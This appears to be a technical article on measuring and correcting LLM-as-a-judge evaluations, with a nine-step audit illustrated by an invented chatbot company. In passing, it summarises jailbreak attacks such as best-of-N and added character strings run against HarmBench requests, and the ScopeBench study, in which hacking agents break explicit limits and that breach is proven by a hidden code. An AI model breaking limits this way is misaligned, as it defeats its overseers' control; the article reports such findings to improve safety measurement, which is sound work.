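The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right rate when only the prevalence has changed, which is the main argument for it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It is badly wrong when the classifier has changed. The PPI++ estimate barely changes in either case because it relies mostly on the old human labels.

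The last two rows are almost impossible to tell apart by flagged share, though the true rate in one is twice that in the other. Only new human labels can show which has happened. If those labels come from a random sample, evaluators can use them for PPI++ and no longer need the old error rates. This is usually safer for tests with new attacks, since an attack that changes the model's outputs may well change the classifier's errors too.

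### One set of error rates for two models

A judge's error rates measured on one model can be badly wrong for another, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Evaluators have a reason to reuse them anyway, because labelling outputs from every model is expensive. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

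| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate anchors | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

No method gave an accurate estimate with a judge this poor. The shared correction made the error larger than it was without correction, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, and its interval also excluded the true value.

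PPI++ can't make shared anchors safe either. Suppose the anchors come from model C and the team wants the rate for model A. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the difference between their flagged shares is *J* times the difference between their true rates. The estimate is then unbiased only if *λ* = 1/*J*, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen formula. That formula multiplies any difference in the judge's errors between the two models by 1/*J*.

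Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, the difference between them, and the interval for that difference. A difference clearly above or below zero rules out a shared correction, but a difference close to zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

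### Judges under attack

Safety researchers routinely make comparisons like these when they rank attacks by how often a judge labels them successful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested such judges against human labels. The study took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, and ran five kinds of attack on four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Some attacks add a meaningless string of characters to the request, while others rephrase it or sample many answers. People rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a 3 or higher counted as harmful.

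The study then compared four published safety judges with these labels on a balanced set of 2,746 outputs, where guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives two figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on outputs from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

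Moving the cut-off doesn't help. On Llama's outputs, the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. A judge with an AUROC of 0.5 typically has a *J* near zero at every cut-off, so its flags would be close to random and the Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by a number close to zero. Even at 0.64, the best possible *J* is only about 0.2 if the scores follow bell curves.

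Combining judges didn't help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. For three of the four judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on outputs that the other three all got wrong.

These results cover only outputs that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, of which people labelled 1,437 (22%) harmful. The test therefore excluded the obvious refusals, which most judges get right. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs and StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of them, including all 220 harmful ones. Another judge guesses at random on those 1,000 and correctly passes the other 9,000. Its overall specificity is 96% and its sensitivity is 50%, so its *J* is 0.46, though only 22% of its flags are right. The coin flip in the title is therefore a fair description of these judges on difficult outputs, but not on all outputs.

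The judges in the study are also fairly old, and a current frontier model might do better. But the difficulty applies to other judges too, because a judge's published accuracy is usually measured on outputs that no attack has distorted.

### Attacks that collect false alarms

Many studies count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the attack's outputs. This favors attacks that make many attempts. With a false positive rate of 1%, an attack that generates 100 harmless outputs has a 63% chance of at least one flag. The best-of-N attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, with small random changes to the spelling. Over 10,000 harmless outputs, a false positive rate of 0.1% would make a false success almost certain.

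The study corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In one comparison, this moved best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. The corrected rate is a good warning, but not an estimate of the true rate. For single outputs, the flagged share times the precision equals the prevalence times the sensitivity, so the product leaves out every harmful output the judge missed. In the running example, the correction would give 14% × 36% = 5%, half the true rate.

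*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. That makes comparisons more reliable, but only for harms that are easy to recognize. A model that fails mainly on subtle requests would look safer than it is.

Where possible, it is better to design the test so that it can prove some violations. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 hacking tasks with explicit limits, such as not changing who owns a support ticket. Each task hides a secret code that an agent can reach only by breaking the limits, so submitting the code proves a violation. This method found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model.

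Agents can also break the rules without submitting the code, so a judge model read the remaining runs and found 331 more violations. Caldwell and colleagues report the proven rate separately from the judge's estimate, which ranges from 13% to 66%, so readers can use the proven rate as a lower bound without trusting the judge. In an audit, the judge caught all 36 violations but raised some false alarms. A sample of 36 is too small to rule out a miss rate of up to about 8%.

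### A reported rate of zero

False alarms inflate a rate, but a classifier can also miss most real problems. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge model scored each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether the agent had passed. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch, and the gate caught two of them. Over several batches, it caught about 18%.

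In another batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct this because, with *p* = 0, its numerator is *Sp* − 1, which is zero or negative, so the estimated failure rate is at most zero.

The gate had almost no sensitivity to this kind of defect, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge's quality scores had no effect on it. If the gate had caught one defective conversation in five, zero flags in 100 would suggest that fewer than about 15% were defective, but that bound doesn't hold when the actual sensitivity is so much lower.

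The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Most of these notes described problems with the order or its confirmation, but the scoring sheet had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization. The judge filed 113 of 114 such notes under brand voice, and none of them led to a failure. Some of the missed problems concerned safety. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm an order already in the cart.

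The numbers come from one company's system and from artificial conversations that favoured difficult situations, so the miss rate may be lower elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a gate with a sensitivity of 18% to 22% flagged failures in 10% of conversations, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the gate's specificity, which they didn't measure.

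### Rare harms

Many harms that safety teams care about occur in far fewer than 10% of cases. When harms are this rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they did for rarely active latents. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The table uses an example from the paper, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%.

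| True prevalence | Flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 8% |

When 1% of views are harmful, the misses and false alarms happen to cancel. At lower rates, false alarms outnumber misses and hide real improvements. If the platform cut harmful views by 90%, from 0.1% to 0.01% of all views, the flagged share would fall by only 43%.

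Correcting for this requires a very precise estimate of the false positive rate. If a team checks 1,000 harmless items and the classifier flags none, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is still 0.3%, three times the prevalence in the third row.

The other difficulty is finding enough harmful items. Pinterest is more likely to select items for labelling if they have many views or a high score from an existing risk model. For three types of content, this raised the share of harmful items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Pinterest then weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the risk model affects the precision of the estimate but doesn't bias it.

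A language model labels the sample, and people check a random subset to measure the model's error rates on the same mix of content. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate. They switch to the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias becomes large enough to look like a real trend. If the reported rate suddenly jumps, they label the same items again and have experts check those that influenced the result most.

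### When a weak classifier is enough

Pinterest uses these labels only for totals, never to remove content or punish users. The best reply to the criticisms above is that someone who wants a population rate doesn't need to know which items are harmful. A weak classifier is good enough for that if its errors are stable and well measured.

The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the exact prevalence for any classifier with a nonzero *J* if the flagged share and the error rates are known. A weak classifier with this correction can give a much better estimate than a much stronger classifier without it. At a prevalence of 1%, an uncorrected classifier with 95% sensitivity and specificity would flag 5.9% of outputs, nearly six times too many, while the weak classifier from the main example would give the right rate after correction.

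Trends are easier still. If the error rates stay the same, the unknown share of false alarms cancels out in a comparison between two months:

$$\pi_2-\pi_1 = \frac{p_2-p_1}{J}$$

If the flagged share rises from 14% to 18% and *J* is 0.4, the prevalence has risen by 10 points. If the team knows only that *J* lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the increase is between 8 and 13 points, which is precise enough for most decisions.

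Measuring a weak classifier well takes many labels, so it makes sense mainly when a team can reuse the measured error rates. With 20,000 random anchors, the classifier in the example would estimate the prevalence to within about 1.1 points. The 20,000 human labels alone would estimate it to within 0.4 points, but only for the month they came from. The team can also use the error rates for later months, as long as they remain valid.

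The most demanding condition is that the classifier, its prompt and its cut-off stay fixed, and that its error rates are the same on the new outputs as on the anchors. A new model, attack or language is a reason to measure the error rates again. If they depend on something observable, such as the length of the answer, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests grouping the outputs by that feature, correcting each group separately and then averaging. The condition also rules out optimizing against the classifier, because an attack that uses the classifier's scores to improve itself will select harmless outputs that the classifier wrongly flags as harmful.

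The anchors also have to include outputs that the classifier didn't flag. Labels on flagged outputs alone can be used to estimate precision, but not sensitivity or specificity, so they don't show how much harm the classifier misses. *J* has to be well above zero, the false positive rate or the uncertainty in it has to be small compared with the prevalence, and the reported interval has to account for the uncertainty in both error rates. If any of this is in doubt, people should label a new random sample, and PPI++ can then add any information the classifier's outputs provide.

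None of these conditions makes an individual flag trustworthy. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the classifier that was right in 36% of its flags at a prevalence of 10% would be right in only 5% at a prevalence of 1%. A team that wants to block outputs or suspend accounts has to measure precision on its own traffic, at the cut-off it uses, and have people review the flags if precision is low.

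## How to test whether agreement is real

Anyone who has to rely on a corrected score can audit it in nine steps.

| Step | What it catches | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down whether the use needs totals, rankings or single cases | Evidence for the wrong kind of claim | Nobody can name a result that would rule the evaluator out |
| 2. Report raw and corrected scores side by side | Gains that come only from a better average and spread | The error falls but the correlation doesn't rise |
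| 3. Fit the correction on items not used for testing | Overfitting | Results get worse on new items |
| 4. Run the same correction on shuffled scores and on a constant | Metrics that reward the right distribution | Shuffled scores or a constant do as well or better |
| 5. Measure association on paired items | Scores with little or no link to the labels | The correlation is too low for the use, or its interval includes zero |
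| 6. Repeat within prompts, topics and groups | Evaluators that recognize only the kind of item, or favour one group | The correlation vanishes within groups, or the average error differs between them |
| 7. Compare with agreement between people | Noisy labels and unclear instructions | People agree with each other much more, or much less, than expected |
| 8. Retest under the shift expected in use | Corrections that no longer fit | The average error changes |
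| 9. Check a consequence that depends on single cases | Agreement that doesn't help with the task | Decisions are no better than those of a simple rule |

An invented company, whose chatbot answers customers' questions, can illustrate the steps. Half the questions are about billing and half about technical faults. A judge model scores the answers in quarter points, and people rate the same answers from 1 to 5. The company has 200 rated answers for fitting a correction and 400 for testing it. To keep the arithmetic simple, every result below equals its expected value.

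### Step 1: Write down the use

The company wants to hold back every answer that scores 1 or 2 until an employee has checked it, so it needs evidence on whether individual scores are accurate. Before looking at any results, it sets two conditions. The judge's scores must have a smaller error than giving every answer the same score, and the held-back answers must include more bad ones than a simple rule would find.

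Neither condition would matter if the company only wanted a monthly average.

### Step 2: Compare raw and corrected scores

The judge scores every answer between 4 and 5, while the human ratings cover the whole scale. The company multiplies each of the judge's scores by 4 and subtracts 15 (an affine rescaling).

| | Raw | Corrected | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
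| Standard deviation | 0.34 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.50 | 0 | |
| Mean absolute error | 1.63 | 1.23 | |
| Exact match | 7% | 26.5% | |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.30 | 0.30 | |

The corrected scores have the same histogram as the human ratings, the error is 25% lower, and the exact-match rate has almost quadrupled. Only the last row shows that the judge ranks the answers no better than before.

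### Step 3: Keep the test items separate

The results in the table come from the 400 test answers, so overfitting can't explain them. Affine rescaling rarely fails this step because it has only two constants to fit. A correction with many parameters fails more easily, especially if answers to the same question appear in both sets.

The items used to test a judge also have to stay out of prompt writing, so prompt writers should have their own set of rated items. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that a judge can overfit to the test items even if someone only reads its disagreements with people and adjusts the prompt. The team then underestimates the judge's error on other items.

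### Step 4: Try shuffled scores and a constant

Next, the company shuffles the judge's raw scores among the answers and corrects them in the same way. Affine rescaling can't spread out identical scores, so a constant judge's corrected scores all equal the anchors' average rating of 3.

| | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected judge | 1.23 | 2.58 | 26.5% |
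| Shuffled judge | 1.54 | 3.70 | 20% |
| Always 3 | 1.15 | 1.85 | 20% |

The judge fails this step because its error is larger than the constant's. It beats the shuffled scores, so a company that tried only those would have passed it. Shuffling shows whether scores contain any information about the items, as it did for explanations of latents, while the constant shows whether that information reduces the error by more than the scores' spread adds to it.

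The judge has a higher exact-match rate than either comparison, which is why a team should choose its metric in step 1. An error measure is more relevant here because the company cares about how far off a score is.

### Step 5: Measure the association

With 400 test answers, the 95% interval for the judge's correlation runs from 0.21 to 0.39. The judge fails again because the whole interval is below 0.5, the level above which matched scores have a lower squared error than a constant. The same correlation could truthfully be reported as highly significant, since the interval is also clearly above zero.

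A team can calculate in advance how many paired items it needs. Fisher's transformation turns a correlation *r* into a quantity that is roughly normal, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for *n* pairs:

$$z(r)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of telling a true correlation *ρ* from zero if

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{z(\rho)}\right)^2+3$$

For a correlation of 0.3, $z(\rho)$ is 0.31 and the formula gives 85 items. Raising the chance of detecting the correlation to 90% requires 113. Showing that a judge is good enough to beat a constant takes many more. If the true correlation is 0.6, a team needs about 383 items for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 0.5. Each group tested separately needs this many items.

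Even for totals, such a weak correlation is worth little. If a team has human labels for $N_{\text{lab}}$ of *N* items, randomly chosen, and combines them with judge scores through prediction-powered inference, the result is about as precise as this many labels alone:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

If the company scored 10,000 answers and had human ratings for 400, the judge would add the equivalent of only 39 human ratings. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and considers a judge not worth using when the squared correlation is below 0.2.

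### Exact match and kappa

For verdicts and whole-number scores, many teams report exact match instead of a correlation. Exact match doesn't correct for agreement by chance, as Cohen's kappa does. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers. The judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, exact match was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa.

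Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to MT-Bench's three balanced labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie), which they think make chance agreement high. But balanced labels do the opposite. If two raters use the labels in the same proportions, chance agreement is the sum of the squared proportions. With two labels, that is 50% for an even split and 82% for a 90–10 split. With three balanced labels it is 33%, so an exact match of 85% would give

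$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.33}{1-0.33}=0.78$$

The paper puts kappa at about 0.48 for such a judge, which would require a chance agreement of 71%.

Ties are a more likely explanation. Exact match left out the comparisons that people had called a tie, while kappa seems to have included them. Judges may rarely call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 did so for 4.25% of single-turn queries. Suppose people call 19% of comparisons a tie, the judge never does, and it gets 85% of the others right. Its agreement over all comparisons is then 69%, chance agreement is 40.5%, and kappa is 0.48. Without the ties, kappa would be 0.70. Chance correction would account for about 15 points of the 37-point gap, and the different treatment of ties would account for the other 22.

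A kappa of 0.48 can mislead someone choosing a judge. It makes the judge look mediocre at picking the better answer, when its main weakness may be that it doesn't recognize ties. Teams should calculate both measures on the same items and report ties separately. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports results both with and without ties. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81%.

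### When skewed labels lower kappa

Chance agreement is high when almost all labels are the same. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) compared a judge with two people on 100 responses from a model operating a ticket machine. Each response got a score of 0, 1 or 2. One person gave the top score to 89 responses and the judge gave it to 73. They agreed exactly on 69%, but their weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.02.

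Hendriks calls this low kappa an artefact of the skewed scores and also reports Gwet's AC2, which was 0.81. But the agreement was hardly better than chance. Two raters who gave top scores this often, but independently of each other, would agree on 65% to 68% of responses. The published figures also imply that shuffling the judge's scores would lower AC2 by less than 0.01, so a high AC2 isn't evidence that the judge can tell responses apart. Nor do skewed scores force kappa to zero, since the other person gave 78 top scores and had a weighted kappa of 0.53 with the judge.

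Still, this result doesn't prove that the judge is useless, because the first person marked down only 11 responses, too few to tell whether the judge can find bad ones. The totals imply that the judge marked down 4 to 7 of those 11, and 20 to 23 of the other 89.

A true prevalence artefact looks different. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%:

| Share of positive items | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Youden's *J* |
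|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Here kappa falls because positive items become rare, even though the judge detects them as well as before. A judge that can't tell items apart has a *J* of zero at any prevalence. Reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* with their intervals therefore distinguishes the two cases. If the intervals are too wide, the team needs to label more of the rare items.

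Kappa cannot measure agreement if one rater always gives the same label. RewardBench's standard files put the better answer first in every pair, so the correct verdict is always "A" and every judge gets a kappa of zero, however accurate it is. When Norman and colleagues randomized the order, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.90.

### Step 6: Look within prompts, topics and groups

The invented company now analyzes its two topics separately. The human ratings and the corrected judge's scores both average 3.75 for billing answers and 2.25 for technical answers. Within each topic, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings is zero, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.14.

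All of the judge's apparent skill came from recognizing the topic. Differences between topics account for 30% of the variance in the human ratings, which matches the judge's overall correlation of 0.30. Shuffling the scores only among answers on the same topic leaves the error at 1.23. Giving every answer the average rating for its topic would halve the squared error, from 2.58 to 1.29, without a judge model.

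A team that uses a judge for best-of-N should repeat the test within each prompt, because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. If a tie counts as half, the invented judge orders 62% of all pairs correctly, but only 50% of pairs on the same topic.

Pooling can hide differences between benchmarks in the same way. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the average score of six language models with the average of 12 people on 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. When items were graded from 0 to 5, the intraclass correlation between the two averages was 0.85 across all items. It was 0.91 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but 0.58 for summaries and 0.52 for MT-Bench answers. Pooling the benchmarks also made the models' agreement with each other look better. The reliability of their average was 0.94 overall but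 0.57 on summaries.

MT-Bench had the lowest correlation of the six benchmarks but also the smallest absolute error, at 8.5% of the scale. This can happen when scores vary little between items, because even predicting the average score for every item would then give a small error. With only 25 items per benchmark, the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between correlations of 0.52 and 0.91 is large.

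A judge can also rank individual items well and still get group averages wrong. Arawjo demonstrates this with evalstats, a software package for analysing judge scores, and 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores showed no clear difference between the topics (p = 0.47), but the average scores from six judge models did (p = 0.0002). The judges scored essays about being busy 0.15 points higher than the raters did, and essays about distance learning 0.06 points lower.

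The usual check would have missed this false difference. Arawjo drew 30 essays per topic, compared the judges with the human raters on those essays, and repeated this 300 times. The median weighted kappa was 0.63, which researchers commonly call "substantial agreement". The judges' scores for the 860 essays stayed the same, so the false difference was there every time. The check therefore missed the same false finding repeatedly, which doesn't mean that every judge with this kappa produces one. With prediction-powered inference, a false difference appeared in 3.7% of the draws, the same share as with the 120 human scores alone.

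Small biases have little effect on item-level agreement but a large effect on comparisons between groups. If a judge favours one group by a fifth of a standard deviation, its kappa hardly changes, but with about 190 items in each group, the bias produces a false statistically significant difference about half the time. A false difference is more likely when the judge's scores contain less random error. This may be why, in Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, the risk of a false difference was highest when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90.

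The company should therefore compare the judge's average error between groups, as well as its correlation within them. With many groups, separate comparisons become noisy. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single statistical model that predicts scores from properties of the grader and the item. This model can estimate, for example, how much more a judge rewards long answers than people do.

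### Step 7: Compare the judge with people

A low correlation may come from noise in the human ratings. To check this, the company has a second person rate the test answers, and the two people's ratings correlate at 0.72 overall and 0.60 within each topic. If their errors are independent, a judge whose scores matched the true quality of every answer would correlate at √0.72 ≈ 0.85 with one person's ratings. Noise in the ratings therefore doesn't explain the judge's correlation of 0.30.

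The comparison has to be fair, though. Many studies compare a judge with the average or median of several people's ratings, and then compare that result with the agreement between individual people. This favours the judge, because averaging removes much of the noise. If two people's ratings correlate at *r* and their errors are independent, one person's correlation with the average of *k* others is

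$$r_k=\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}}$$

If the ratings of any two people correlate at *r* = 0.4, one person's ratings should correlate at about 0.55 with the average of five others. A judge that scored 0.5 against that average would seem to beat people if compared with the 0.4 between individuals, but a person would score higher on the same test.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined this problem in three datasets about software. They grouped items by how much people agreed on them, and compared the judge with a person whose ratings they had left out of the median. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

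In one dataset, six people rated how well messages explained the reason for a code change. On the half of the messages that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while agreement between people was only 0.40. But a person's agreement with the median of the other five was 0.57, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

Even with a fair baseline, GPT-4-turbo led the left-out person by 0.43 on the most disputed summaries of Java and Python code. The researchers had selected these summaries because the people disagreed about them, which lowered the people's measured agreement to about zero. GPT-4-turbo's ratings weren't used in the selection. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and selected summaries by the disagreement of the other two raters, that person led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. So the judge's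 lead on disputed items isn't evidence that it is better than people. Over all items, the best judge from each original study did worse than the left-out person on every criterion.

The team also proposes a score that combines this step with the shuffled comparison in step 4. For each item *i*, let $D_i$ be the judge's average distance from the human ratings, $C_i$ the average distance between people, and $R_i$ the expected distance of random scores drawn from the overall human distribution. *Human-ceiling agreement* is

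$$\text{HCA}=\frac{\sum_i w_i(R_i-D_i)}{\sum_i w_i(R_i-C_i)},\qquad w_i=\max(0,R_i-C_i)$$

The measure is 0 for random scores and 1 for a judge whose scores are as close to people's as people's are to each other. Items on which people agree count most. GPT-5.5 got −0.42, worse than random, when it rated how concise summaries of Java code were. Because the formula uses distances, a judge that is simply too harsh can also get a negative value, so a team should check the correlation between the judge's scores and people's before rejecting the judge.

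### When several ratings are defensible

People may also disagree because more than one rating is reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual instruction to choose a single label can make a good judge look bad in such cases.

Suppose 50 of 100 comments are clear cases, and the other 50 could reasonably be called toxic or not toxic. A person and a judge label the clear cases identically, but when they have to choose one label for each unclear comment, the person always picks "not toxic" and the judge always picks "toxic". They agree on only 50% of the comments, although they would agree on all 100 if both could mark every reasonable label. A filter that removed every comment marked as possibly toxic would then make the same decisions with either one's labels.

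Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from single labels alone how many raters considered both options reasonable, unless the instructions say how to label unclear items.

The team tested eight language models on toxicity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement on single labels, and Mistral Small ranked second to last. When the team instead scored the models by whether they would make the same filtering decisions as people, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude did 30% worse. The original human raters had given only single labels, so these rankings depend on the team's simulation of which other labels the raters might have accepted. The models are also old, so the result is more useful as a warning about the method than as a ranking.

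The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters when to use it. Without that option, raters can mark every label they find reasonable. A team that already has single labels can collect both a single label and all reasonable labels for about 100 items. In the simulations, this worked nearly as well as having both for every item.

### Step 8: Retest after the expected change

The invented company plans to release a new version of its chatbot that gives better technical answers. When people rate a sample from the new version, the average for technical answers rises from 2.25 to 3.25, which raises the overall average from 3.0 to 3.5. The judge's average is still 3.0, because its scores depend only on the topic. The corrected scores had exactly the right average for the old version, but they can't show whether the new one is better.

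Changing the task can matter as much as changing the model. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct. Kappa varied little between judges on MT-Bench, so a small difference in kappa could change a judge's rank a lot. But on JudgeBench, Llama's kappa was 0.28 and the best judge's was 0.88.

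Changes to the prompt also need testing. Li and colleagues asked six models to score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. After they converted the scores to a common scale, a model's intraclass correlation with itself across the three scales averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for MT-Bench answers. A team that changes the scale should fit a new correction and test the judge again.

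Repeating the same prompt isn't enough to test whether agreement is real. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran it several times on the same prompts, with a reliability of 0.99. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, its verdict changed on 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench comparisons.

### Step 9: Check a consequence

The last test is whether the scores lead to better decisions. The invented company would check which answers the judge would hold back.

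People rated 160 of the 400 test answers 1 or 2, and the judge would also hold back 160, but only 89 answers are in both groups.

| Which 160 answers the company holds back | Bad answers among them |
|---|---|
| Any, at random | 64 |
| Those with corrected scores of 1 or 2 | 89 |
| Technical answers, at random | 104 |

The judge does better than choosing at random from all answers but worse than the simple rule. In a live test, the people who rate the answers should not know the judge's scores, and they should rate a random sample of the answers the judge would have released. Until the company has a better judge, it should let its employees check randomly chosen technical answers.
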